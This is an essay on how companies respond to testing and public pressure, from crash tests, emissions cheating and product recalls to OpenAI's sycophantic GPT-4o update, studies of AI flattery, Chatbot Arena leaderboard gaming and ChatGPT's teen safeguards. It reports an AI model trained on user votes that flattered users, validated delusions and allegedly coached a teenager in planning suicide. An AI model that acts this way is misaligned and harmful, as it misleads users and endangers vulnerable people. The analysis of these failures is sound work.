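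Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the gap in 2014 by fitting portable equipment to cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Volkswagen blamed technical problems, and in December 2014 it began recalling American cars for a software update. California's regulators tested the updated cars and found emissions were still well over the limit. The recall was a visible response that left the fault largely in place. Volkswagen admitted what the software did only after regulators made clear they would not approve its 2016 diesel models.

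Toyota's repair to the RAV4 was a narrow improvement. It reduced the fault only in the tested conditions, but those could occur on the road, as when a driver's left front corner hit a tree. Volkswagen's software was a deception because it lowered measured emissions without lowering emissions on the road. A tester can distinguish the two by recreating the tested conditions without any sign of a test. The RAV4 would still protect its driver, while the Volkswagen would go back to polluting. A narrow improvement can also mislead buyers, who could easily have assumed that the RAV4's good rating covered both front seats. But the institute published what it tested, and it had encouraged carmakers to begin with the driver's side.

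The best way to keep carmakers from improving only the tested part is to leave them unsure which part will be tested. Mays noted that the institute's roof-strength test chose the left or right side at random, so a carmaker that strengthened only one side had an even chance of failing. Keeping the whole test secret would go too far, because carmakers could not learn from the protocol what to strengthen. A tester can instead publish the type of crash without saying which side it will test. Once most products pass, it also needs to add new conditions, using deaths or insurance claims to choose them. The same applies to anyone who grades products publicly, including the groups that publish AI safety scorecards.

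Choosing a side at random would not have caught Volkswagen, whose software recognised when a car was in the laboratory. Detecting the cheating took measurements in ordinary use, and the European Union added on-road emissions tests to its approval rules for new cars in 2017. The tester also needs control over the evidence. For the passenger-side test, IIHS accepts video and data from carmakers' own crashes if the model already rates good on the driver's side, and it runs occasional audit tests. For example, Fiat Chrysler ran the test behind the 2019 Ram 1500 pickup's passenger-side rating, according to IIHS's *2019 Ram 1500*. This lets the institute rate more models than it could crash itself, but a carmaker could run several tests and submit the best one, and probably only the audits would reveal this.

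## Product recalls: the announcement and the repair

Toyota could protect front passengers by changing the RAV4s it had yet to build. A firm recalling a dangerous product has to deal with the ones it has already sold. It can announce the recall to everyone in an afternoon, but the hazard remains until owners return the product, have it repaired or throw it away.

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), a federal agency, oversees recalls of most household goods, from toys and cribs to treadmills. A firm must tell CPSC immediately once it has good reason to think a product has a dangerous defect. CPSC staff then judge how serious the hazard is and negotiate a plan with the firm, usually for a refund, replacement or repair. Under a programme called Fast Track, a firm that stops selling the product at once can skip this hazard assessment. After the recall is announced, the firm sends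 CPSC monthly reports on how many units it has corrected.

Nearly all recalls are voluntary because it takes CPSC a long time to order one. It must first hold an administrative hearing, and the firm can then go to federal court. The Government Accountability Office found in *Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2020) that CPSC had sought only six mandatory recalls since 2010. Most took more than a year, and one took almost seven. A product can stay on sale in the meantime.

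CPSC can also warn the public without the firm's agreement, though it must normally give the firm 15 days to comment on the facts first. It issued two such warnings between 2010 and October 2019. They have since become common, with 38 in 2023 and 63 in 2024, according to *Safe at Home* (2025) by the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund.

### How many products get corrected

CPSC measures recalls by the correction rate, the number of units refunded, replaced or repaired divided by the number recalled. This rate mixes goods in warehouses and shops, which the firm can withdraw itself, with goods in homes. Suppose a firm recalls 100,000 heaters, withdraws the 60,000 that are unsold, and gets a response from a tenth of the people who own the rest. The correction rate is 64%, but 36,000 dangerous heaters remain in homes.

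The best-known official figure comes from a 2017 CPSC workshop, which *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report* (Williams, 2018) summarises. CPSC has also published a rate for all recalls in each fiscal year, most recently in its annual performance report for 2020, *2020 APR* (2021). For newer recalls, *Recall Reality* (Kids In Danger, 2024) analyses firms' progress reports on children's products, which the nonprofit obtained through freedom of information requests.

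| Recalls covered | All units corrected | Units in homes corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 865 defect cases closed in the mid-2010s (workshop figures) | 65% | about 6% |
| All recalls, fiscal year 2017 (CPSC) | 41% | not given |
| All recalls, fiscal year 2018 (CPSC) | 17.4% | not given |
| All recalls, fiscal year 2019 (CPSC) | 21.4% | not given |
| All recalls, fiscal year 2020 (CPSC) | 32.6% | not given |
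| 34 children's products recalled in 2022 (Kids In Danger) | 46% | 22% |

Kids In Danger averaged across products, so a small recall counted as much as a huge one. It asked for 96 reports, but only 34 contained at least nine months of usable data. CPSC had redacted another 23 under a law that gives manufacturers a say over what the agency releases about them. The recalls in the redacted reports were on average 4.7 times the size of the ones with usable data. The public could read 17 months of progress reports on a recall of 84 baby mirrors, but none on the recall of 2.2 million MamaRoo baby rockers.

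The correction rate can also understate success. GAO points out that someone who hears about a dangerous fast-food toy will probably throw it away instead of claiming a replacement. But people are unlikely to throw away a treadmill. Firms also supply the figures themselves, and GAO found that a quarter of firms had sent in less than half of the monthly reports they owed.

Injuries after a recall are a more independent measure, since a firm cannot reduce them by filing paperwork. *An Analysis of Consumer Product Recalls in 2023*, by the product safety consultant Don Mays (2024), described further infant deaths in inclined sleepers after their makers had recalled them.

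As CPSC has told Congress, announcing a recall is only the first of several steps. If 60% of owners hear about a recall, 70% of those check whether they own the product, and half of those act, only 21% of the products are corrected. A press release misses many buyers and reaches people who never bought the product. Contacting buyers directly shortens the process, and Williams reports that recalls with direct notice have been the most effective.

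The public rarely learns which firms complete their recalls. Consumer Reports (2022) and other consumer groups asked CPSC to publish each firm's participation rate regularly. CPSC posts *Monthly Progress Reports* for recalls since August 2022, but Kids In Danger complained that the files don't show how many months of data each figure covers. The highlights of CPSC's *Agency Financial Report* (2026) include figures for how quickly the agency handled cases in 2025 and how many people engaged with its social media posts, but no correction rate.

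### Peloton's treadmill

Peloton, an American fitness company, sold the Tread+, a treadmill with a slatted belt, for more than $4,000. From December 2018 it received reports that the machine had pulled people, pets or objects under its rear end. By the time Peloton told CPSC about the problem, it had more than 150 such reports, including 13 injuries and the death of a child, according to CPSC's *Peloton Agrees to Pay $19 Million Civil Penalty* (2023). The child died in early 2021.

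On 17 April 2021 CPSC warned households with small children or pets to stop using the Tread+, and released a video of the machine dragging a child underneath. Peloton refused to recall the treadmill, called the warning inaccurate and misleading, and told owners they could keep using the machine if they followed the safety instructions. Consumer Reports withdrew its recommendation of the treadmill.

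On 5 May, 18 days after the warning, Peloton and CPSC announced a recall of about 125,000 machines. Peloton's chief executive, John Foley, apologised and said the company had been wrong to resist CPSC's request.

Peloton's recall offered to refund owners or move the treadmill for free to a room that children could not enter. The company also added a software passcode lock, which could make the machine safer without a return. The treadmill had no approved physical repair until 2023, when CPSC accepted a rear guard.

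CPSC's penalty announcement doesn't include the number of machines that Peloton refunded or repaired, and CPSC's public data on recall progress begin with recalls made more than a year later. If owners had responded at the 22% rate that Kids In Danger found for children's products, about 27,500 machines would have been refunded or repaired and 97,500 would not. The true figure could be higher, because Peloton knew who its customers were and a refund was worth thousands of dollars, or lower, because owners who liked the treadmill and had no children had little reason to give it up.

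Each family knew about its own accident, but only Peloton had all the reports, so for more than two years the public could not see the pattern and react to it. The legal duty to report is supposed to close that gap, but Peloton ignored it as the reports mounted.

Peloton agreed to a recall 18 days after CPSC issued its warning, whereas a mandatory recall would probably have taken more than a year. This suggests that publicity determined the speed. But the warning came from a regulator that could sue, so the same video might not have had the same effect if a newspaper had published it.

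After the recall, legal power did more than public attention. It is illegal to sell a recalled product, and CPSC charged Peloton with distributing 38 recalled treadmills after the announcement. In January 2023 Peloton agreed to pay $19.065 million. Of this, $16.025 million was for late reporting, the most the law allowed for the period, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter in *CPSC's Civil Penalty Settlement with Peloton Has a Big Number* (2023). Peloton also had to run a stricter compliance programme and report on it every year for five years. Public attention would probably not have secured these requirements, since few people were still following the story.

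### What a recall costs a firm

Peloton's shares fell by about 15% on the day of the recall, which cost its shareholders far more than the later penalty. Economists estimate such losses by comparing a share's movement around an announcement with the movement expected given the wider market. If a firm worth $10 billion falls by 3% on a day when the market's movement implies a fall of 1%, they attribute the other 2%, or $200 million, to the news.

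Jarrell and Peltzman (1985), in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, applied this method to drugs and cars. They found that shareholders lost much more than the direct cost of destroying or repairing the products, and that competitors' shareholders lost money too. The result seemed to show that unsafe firms lose more from damage to their reputations than from regulators' penalties.

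Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) re-examined the earlier evidence on car recalls, corrected errors in the data, and found little sign of a significant loss for either the recalling firms or their rivals. But Barber and Darrough (1996), in *Product Reliability and Firm Value*, found that car recalls between 1973 and 1992 did lower the share prices of both American and Japanese carmakers. So investors do seem to punish recalls, but the size of the punishment is uncertain and probably varies a great deal between a routine recall and one like Peloton's.

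Sales show more directly what customers do. In 2007, recalls of toys and other children's products rose by 80%, mostly because of lead paint on toys made in China, according to NBER's *The Consumer Response to the 2007 Toy Recalls*. Freedman, Kearney and Lederman (2012) found in *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects* that manufacturers with recalls then sold fewer of the types of toy involved, relative to their other toys. Sales of their dissimilar toys did not suffer. But manufacturers with no recalls also lost a lot of sales.

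A weakening economy could also have reduced toy sales that winter. But Freedman and colleagues found in their earlier working paper that toy firms' share prices also fell across the industry. The customers' reaction was reasonable because lead in paint is a credence quality, one that buyers can't readily check even after purchase. A parent who learns that one firm's Chinese factory used lead paint has some reason to suspect the factory that supplies another firm.

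Such a shared penalty weakens each firm's reason to be careful. Suppose a firm loses D if it has a recall, and S if it has none but a rival does. If the chance of a rival's recall is q, avoiding its own recall is worth

D − q·S

If D is 10 and S is 8, avoiding a recall is worth 10 to the firm when its rivals are certain to have none, 6 when there is an even chance that a rival will have one, and 2 when a rival's recall is certain. Careful firms therefore gain least in a year like 2007, when customers are most worried about safety.

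Because the whole industry shares the loss, it has a reason to accept common rules. Public anger in 2007 led to the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008, which limited lead and required independent testing of most children's products. Public pressure thus brought repair through a law that applied to every firm, including those that customers had not singled out.

### A reason to wait

Customers and investors cannot punish a firm for a defect they don't know about, so they punish it when it discloses one. Apple's old rating reset discouraged updates in a similar way, because developers lost their star ratings when they released a fix.

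Suppose that announcing a recall costs a firm R, including lost sales and reputation. If it stays silent, there is a chance p that the defect comes out anyway, and the firm then pays R plus an additional amount F for having hidden it. Silence is cheaper on average when p(R + F) is less than R, or when

p < R/(R + F)

For violations since 2022, federal law has capped civil penalties at $17.15 million per related series, according to Consumer Reports. If a firm loses $100 million whenever a defect becomes public, and being caught hiding it adds only the maximum penalty, silence costs less on average unless the chance of discovery is above 85%. If a harsher public reaction doubles the loss to $200 million, the threshold rises to 92%. Raising the penalty to $100 million while the loss stays at $100 million lowers the threshold to 50%. Heavier punishment for having a defect therefore gives firms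 more reason to hide it, unless the punishment for hiding it rises as well.

In practice, F also includes lawsuits over later injuries, and conscience or fear of prison may influence managers. U.S. PIRG Education Fund's *Safe at Home* (2024) reports that the first criminal convictions for failing to report a defect came in 2023. Any firm that must report its own failures faces the same calculation, including AI companies that disclose incidents with their models.

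Research on the timing of car recalls supports the idea that firms avoid standing out. In *Hiding in the Herd*, Mukherjee, Ball and colleagues (2022) studied 3,117 recalls by carmakers between 1966 and 2013 and found that 73% came in clusters. The first firm in a cluster had a share price drop up to 67% larger than those of the firms that followed. Clustering alone doesn't prove that carmakers wait for another firm to go first, since those that share a supplier may also recall cars at about the same time. But the smaller drop for followers gives them a reason to wait.

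*Does It Pay to Recall Your Product Early?* (Eilert, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2017) found that carmakers took longer to recall cars with more severe problems, and that investors punished delays. If managers expected that punishment, it was not enough to make them act fastest on the most dangerous defects.

Household goods show similar delays. U.S. PIRG Education Fund describes a juicer that was recalled after two years and 261 complaints. It also counted 869 injuries linked to products recalled in 2024, up from 549 the year before, though a single large recall can move such totals. In August 2026 another treadmill company agreed to pay $16.875 million to settle charges that it had reported a fall hazard late, according to CPSC's *Johnson Health Tech Trading Agrees to Pay $16.875 Million Civil Penalty* (2026). The amount is close to the legal maximum. Penalties of this size either did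 not deter a second treadmill firm or came too late to do so.

The chance of discovery depends partly on how many people are looking. CPSC's *Performance Budget Request to Congress* (2025) proposed cutting the agency's staff from 534 to 459.

### Sellers without a name to protect

Sellers on online marketplaces may have little reputation to lose. A seller who can close one account and open another has less reason than Peloton did to hide a defect, but also less reason to pay for refunds. By September 2025, almost 92% of the Chinese products recalled that year had links to platforms such as Amazon, Temu and Shein, according to CPSC (2025). This figure comes from the agency's own counts of its work and doesn't measure how long sellers waited.

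CPSC increasingly acts without the seller. By its own count, it sent marketplaces more than 88,250 notices in 2025 to take down recalled or illegal products, about 50% more than the year before. A takedown prevents further sales but does nothing about products people already own. Public warnings have the same weakness because they usually come with no refund or repair. PIRG repeated this criticism in March 2026, according to Product Safety Letter's *PIRG Urges Changes to CPSC's Recall System* (2026).

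CPSC has tried to shift the duty to recall products to firms with a reputation to protect. In 2024 it ruled that Amazon is a distributor of the goods it stores and ships for other sellers, which makes Amazon responsible for recalling them. Amazon sued in 2025 to overturn the decision. Amazon has the address of everyone who bought these goods, so it could notify them directly, which is the most effective method.

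## User votes on AI answers: the flattering ChatGPT update and model leaderboards

A recalled treadmill stays dangerous until its owner acts, but a company that runs its product on its own servers can withdraw a faulty version from everyone in a day. OpenAI did this in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The update had made the model sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with users and flattered them too much.

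User ratings had helped cause the flattery. ChatGPT users can give an answer a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and OpenAI had given these votes a new role in training the model. A hotel has to act on its bad reviews before anything changes, whereas votes used in training change the model directly, pushing it toward answers that earn more thumbs-up votes.

### How the votes reached the model

OpenAI said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, describes the training step by step.

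OpenAI gives a base model further training, called post-training. It first trains the model on ideal answers written by people or by existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave), and whether users like it. The weight of each signal affects how the finished model behaves.

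The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and fresher data. One of them added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also thought the votes probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

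An example with invented numbers shows how changes that pass when tested one at a time can fail together. Suppose a user plans to put their savings into a friend's restaurant, and the primary signal scores a frank answer 0.3 higher than a flattering one. Three changes each favour the flattering answer by 0.15. With any one of them, the frank answer still wins by 0.15. With two, the answers tie, and with all three, the flattering answer wins by 0.15.

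Users can also vote within seconds of reading an answer, long before anyone knows whether the restaurant will survive. Pleasantness is an experience quality, which users can judge as they read. The soundness of personal advice is often closer to a credence quality, which is hard to judge even afterwards, so the votes reward pleasantness. This is the multitasking problem, and here the votes are part of the reward used to train the model.

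### Why the tests looked good

Before a release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, using fixed sets of test prompts on subjects such as maths, coding and chat. Experts also talked to the model in what the company called "vibe checks". Safety tests mostly covered harm by malicious users. Finally, in an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their votes, their preferences between pairs of answers, and how they used the product.

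The offline evaluations looked good, but none of those OpenAI used to decide on launches tracked sycophancy. The A/B test looked good because users who tried the new version liked it. Some experts said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went with the positive results and launched the update, a decision it later described as the wrong call.

The A/B test could hardly have caught the fault, because it counted thumbs-up votes and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn them. A hotel would make the same mistake if it judged its apologies by its own TripAdvisor rating. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, thought the biggest failure was letting automated tests and A/B results overrule the experts.

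The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees about the dispute. It reported that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns and that the company overruled the team when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. In its own account, OpenAI says that some testers worried about tone and style but doesn't mention the team or the return visits, although it lists usage patterns among the things an A/B test measures.

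OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The rollback was both a visible response and a substantive fix, and it was far quicker than Peloton's recall.

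The rollback restored a model that already had a milder form of the fault. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had been receiving puzzling emails since March, before the April update, from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else did, according to the Times investigation republished in The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025). The investigation identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with the chatbot, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Several families have sued, including over conversations with teenagers. Nobody can say how many of these cases the April update affected.

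### What OpenAI promised and what it did

Four later publications help to check the promises, about a dozen in all, in OpenAI's two accounts. *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) is the safety report on the model that replaced GPT-4o in August 2025. *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) followed in October. *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes the company's notice of a change to GPT-5's tone. In a January post, OpenAI (2026) explained the retirement of its older models.

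| Promise in spring 2025 | What outsiders could see afterwards |
|---|---|
| Test for sycophancy before each launch | OpenAI published sycophancy scores with GPT-5 |
| Steer training away from sycophancy | OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a reward signal that scored sycophancy |
| Test model behaviour more broadly | New test sets in October 2025, including one on emotional reliance |
| Announce even subtle changes | A public notice when OpenAI made GPT-5 slightly warmer |
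| Give users more control over ChatGPT's style | A choice of styles such as "Friendly", and settings for warmth and enthusiasm |
| Block a launch over behaviour, even if A/B tests look good | Little, since a blocked launch leaves no trace unless the company announces it |
| Give more weight to hands-on testers | Little, since the decisions are internal |

OpenAI also promised a pre-launch test phase that users could join, but only "in some cases", so a launch without one would not break the promise.

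OpenAI evidently kept the promises that outsiders can check. The two promises they can't check would have stopped the April update, because testers had noticed the problem but it had not appeared in the numbers. The new style setting is also an odd remedy for flattery, since it lets people who want more flattery choose a warmer chatbot.

The change to training is the best candidate for a substantive fix. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that system prompts are easy to change but affect a model's answers less than post-training does. For GPT-5 it therefore scored answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal. On a fixed set of prompts, where a lower score means less sycophancy, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 model 0.052, and a version that reasons at length before answering 0.040. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophantic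 answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

These are large improvements over the GPT-4o that users had after the rollback, but they were not measured independently. OpenAI designed the score, trained the model to do well on this kind of score, and reported the results itself. A model can learn to avoid the particular phrases that a grader penalises, much as some carmakers strengthened only the side that the institute tested.

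### Outside measurements of flattery

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested eleven models, including GPT-5, between March and August 2025. They gave the models 3,027 requests for personal advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong, and several thousand statements describing harmful acts such as deceiving someone. They counted how often each model explicitly approved of what the person had done.

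Human advisers endorsed the person's action in 39% of the advice requests, and even the least sycophantic model in the final version of the study did so far more often. The models sided with the writer in 51% of the Reddit posts, though readers had sided with the writer in none. In one post described by The Decoder, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. The top-voted human reply said that having no bins meant visitors should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the intention to clean up commendable.

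These results need not conflict with OpenAI's figures, because a model can flatter users two-thirds less than its predecessor and still approve of them much more than people do. The GPT-4o version that Cheng and colleagues tested dated from November 2024, so the model was already too approving five months before the update that caused the outcry.

The evidence on later models is mixed. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent 60 standard opening messages to 54 models from eight companies and found no clear trend in sycophancy over time. But a Stanford study, reported by the Russian magazine TechInsider in Gubailovsky's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, found that agreement with the user had grown, while almost half of the other known weaknesses of language models had disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described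 them. In October 2026, eighteen months after OpenAI had promised to deal with the problem, PCWPlus' Hungarian article *Egy korszak véget ér* described the company as putting increasing effort into making ChatGPT contradict users when they are wrong.

Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure sycophancy. In one common test, they challenge a model's correct answer and count how often it gives way. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites a study in which a bare "are you sure?" changed the answer in 46% of cases, averaged over ten models. It also cites evidence that models yield at very different rates depending on whether the user phrases a claim as a statement or a question. Researchers usually score the results with software that nobody has checked against human judgement, according to evidence cited in the same paper. A model may also change its answer for reasons unrelated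 to the user's opinion, so *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), which covers eleven recent models including GPT-6 Astra, pairs each test conversation with a control that differs only in the user's line. Until researchers settle on a measure, a company can truthfully report that its own score has fallen while an outside test shows little change.

### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which it had trained to flatter users less, and immediately removed the older models from ChatGPT. According to Surge AI, a company that supplies human evaluations of AI models, some users complained that GPT-5 was stiff and robotic and that GPT-4o had been more personable and human.

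OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. It later said that they had wanted more time to move work such as brainstorming for creative projects, and that they preferred the older model's conversational style and warmth. The company also made GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier", adding phrases such as "Good question" or "Great start", and said internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. The developer who quoted the notice on the forum was irritated that "Great question!" had started appearing in answers.

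The same feedback shaped the next two models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o, because those improvements were in place and only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure understates the demand, because OpenAI had brought the model back only for subscribers. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of the people who could choose it. TechRadar reported renewed anger at the decision, and *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described people trying to recreate the model.

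OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Developers could still use it through the company's API, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. This time the company did not reverse its decision, perhaps because it had already given most of the protesters a warmer replacement.

Public pressure therefore moved OpenAI in opposite directions within four months. In April people complained that the model was too flattering, and in August a different group complained that its successor was too cold. OpenAI could not satisfy both groups by following their complaints. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), an analysis of online discussions, found that about 9.5% of them raised serious concerns about ChatGPT's sycophancy, such as its approval of harmful ideas, while about 10% were positive about it, often from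 people who found it supportive.

### Do people prefer flattering answers?

Experiments can distinguish a preference for flattery from a preference for a familiar product. The final version of Cheng, Lee and colleagues' study, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), includes three experiments with 2,405 American participants. In two of them, people imagined themselves as the person Reddit readers had judged to be at fault in a quarrel, then read an answer that either approved of their behaviour or criticised it. In the third, 800 people chatted for eight rounds about a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed either to approve of their behaviour or to criticise it.

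Participants rated the flattering answers 9 to 15% higher in quality. In the two experiments that tested an AI's answers directly, they trusted the flattering version 6 to 9% more and were 13% more willing to use it again. Flattery also made them less willing to apologise or make amends and more convinced that they had been right, by 25% in the live chat and by up to 62% in the imagined quarrels. When participants wrote a letter to the other person, 75% of those who had read critical answers apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattering ones. Much of the harm from that difference falls on the other person in the quarrel, who cannot rate the AI's answer.

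Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the lack of a neutral chatbot as a limitation. Their critical version treated the user's behaviour as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, so some participants may simply have disliked being told off. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) included a neutral chatbot in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They had 500 people talk to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, unlabelled and in random order, and asked which they would like to continue with. The flattering one was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one tended to say that it gave the most objective advice.

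Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Users of the flattering chatbot found the conversations more helpful and felt better afterward than users of the neutral one. They also ended up slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). This harm was small, but it arose outside the chat, so ratings of the chatbot's answers could not measure it.

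Conlon and Schwardmann reached a more reassuring result with 1,500 participants, each of whom made ten decisions from a set of thirty, such as how to invest money or how much to give away. An ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported what the user already leaned towards. Prompting the chatbot to be more sycophantic raised the gap to 59 points. Participants found this version less useful and enjoyable, and were somewhat less keen to use it again. Talking to the ordinary chatbot pulled people away from their initial leanings by 0.22 standard deviations on average, because it still told them things they hadn't considered.

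The experiments compared different things. Cheng and colleagues and Ibrahim and colleagues found that people like a flattering chatbot more than a critical or neutral one. Conlon and Schwardmann, who tested even more flattery than leading models already provide, found that people don't want it. Their tasks were also mostly impersonal, and people may want approval more after an argument with a sister than when choosing investments. If users like flattery up to a point, training on their votes should push a model to that point, and users should start complaining only when it goes further.

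*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) measured how people's trust in a chatbot varied with three parts of sycophancy. Trust was lower when the chatbot seemed obsequious (correlations of about −0.3) and higher when it seemed excited (about 0.25), but it had almost no relation to uncritical agreement (−0.01 to 0.02). Users therefore seem to penalise a chatbot for fawning but not for agreeing with them when they are wrong, which is the part of sycophancy most likely to harm them.

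This would explain why the April update drew complaints within days, while the milder habit of approving of everything had lasted for months with few complaints. It also suggests that if a company fixed only what users complain about, its chatbot would drop the gushing compliments but still take the user's side.

### Voting between two anonymous answers

AI companies also compete for votes in public. On Chatbot Arena, a website that researchers started in 2023, anyone can type a question, see answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the better one. Hiding the names stops people from voting for a brand. The site uses the Bradley–Terry method to turn the votes into a score for each model, taking into account the strength of its opponents. A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of votes against its rival. Developers advertise a high rank as proof of quality.

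Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They found that a few large companies could test many versions of a model privately on the site and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions shortly before it released Llama 4 in April 2025, or 43 including those on a separate leaderboard for images. Google tested ten in the first three months of that year, and academic laboratories tested none.

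Picking the best of several scores raises the result even if the models are identical. Scores on the site typically had a margin of error of about 20 points either way, so luck alone moves a score by around 10 points. The luckiest of 27 identical models would, on average, score about 20 points too high. The researchers tested this by submitting two identical copies of one of their own models without telling the site. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

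Luck of this kind should fade as new votes come in after the release. But a version that really suits the site's voters keeps its advantage, and private testing helps a company find it. The size of the total gain is uncertain. Describing their simulation, Singh and colleagues put it at about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another.

The site also sends companies the questions that users ask their models. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of this data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with publicly downloadable weights together accounted for 29.7%. The researchers then trained a model on mixtures containing increasing shares of the data. As the share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a test that closely mimics the leaderboard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. It gained little on other tasks, so a company could use this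 data to climb the ranking without improving its model much elsewhere.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* comes mostly from researchers at Cohere, which competes with these companies and had noticed that the site showed its models to voters less often. They disclose this, and the experiment with identical models doesn't depend on anyone's good faith. They estimated the amount of private testing from models they identified in a sample of contests, and they consider the estimates conservative.

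Meta's entry showed how far a ranked model could differ from the released one. When the company launched Llama 4 Maverick, it advertised a score that put the model second on the leaderboard. That score belonged to an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation and that the public could not download. LMArena, which runs the site, said Meta should have made this clearer and announced changes to its own policies. When LMArena added the downloadable version, it ranked about thirty places lower.

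Meta's leaderboard entry resembles Volkswagen's diesel cars more than Toyota's RAV4, because the public could not get the Llama model that had won the votes. But unlike Volkswagen, Meta disclosed part of the difference by labelling its entry experimental.

LMArena disputed the findings of *The Leaderboard Illusion*. It said that it had published its policy in March 2024 on testing unreleased models, that any developer could submit models, and that submitting more models than another company is not unfair to that company. It also rejected the proposal to publish every private score, arguing that the public cannot try unreleased models, but it agreed to change how it chooses which models to show voters.

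The objection about unreleased models is partly right, since a score for a discarded prototype doesn't much help someone choose a chatbot. But to judge the score of the version a company kept, readers need to know how many it tried. Singh and colleagues proposed a published limit on private versions, such as three at a time, and a ban on withdrawing scores. A limit would reduce the advantage of testing many versions without revealing a company's plans. The leaderboard would still reward answers that strangers prefer after a quick reading, and the experiments on flattery suggest that agreeing with the user is one way to win that preference.

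## Chatbot safeguards for teenagers: new settings and outside tests

People who vote for an agreeable chatbot answer judge only how it reads. An agreeable answer may be dangerous for a teenager in distress, and a parent who could recognize the danger never sees the answer. Pressure to protect young users has therefore come mostly from bereaved families, legislators and researchers who pose as children. OpenAI has responded with parental controls and a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. Character.AI, whose app lets people talk to invented characters, eventually stopped offering open-ended chat to under-18s.

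### OpenAI after the Raine lawsuit

In early August 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, published a test in which its researchers posed as vulnerable teenagers and classed more than half of ChatGPT's 1,200 answers as dangerous. OpenAI replied that its work on such responses was ongoing, according to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*.

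On 26 August the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI. He had died by suicide that April, shortly before the flattering update to GPT-4o. They alleged that ChatGPT had coached him in planning his death, and that OpenAI's software had tracked warning signs but never passed a conversation to a human reviewer. OpenAI said the family had quoted the chats selectively, and argued in court that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, according to PolitiFact. A lawyer for the family called it disingenuous to shift the blame. The number of referrals doesn't settle the dispute, which is about what else ChatGPT told him.

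OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* on the day of the lawsuit. The post said that ChatGPT refers people with suicidal thoughts to helplines, and that a small team reviews the conversations of users who plan to harm others. Earlier that year, the company's investigators had looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm, according to the New York Times investigation republished by Khaleej Times.

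O'Brien (2025) reported in *ChatGPT went from homework helper to confidant to 'suicide coach'* that parents whose children had died testified in Congress on 16 September. OpenAI launched parental controls on 29 September. A parent who links an account to a teenager's can set quiet hours, restrict sensitive content, and receive an alert if software and trained reviewers find signs of serious risk. The alert does not include the conversation.

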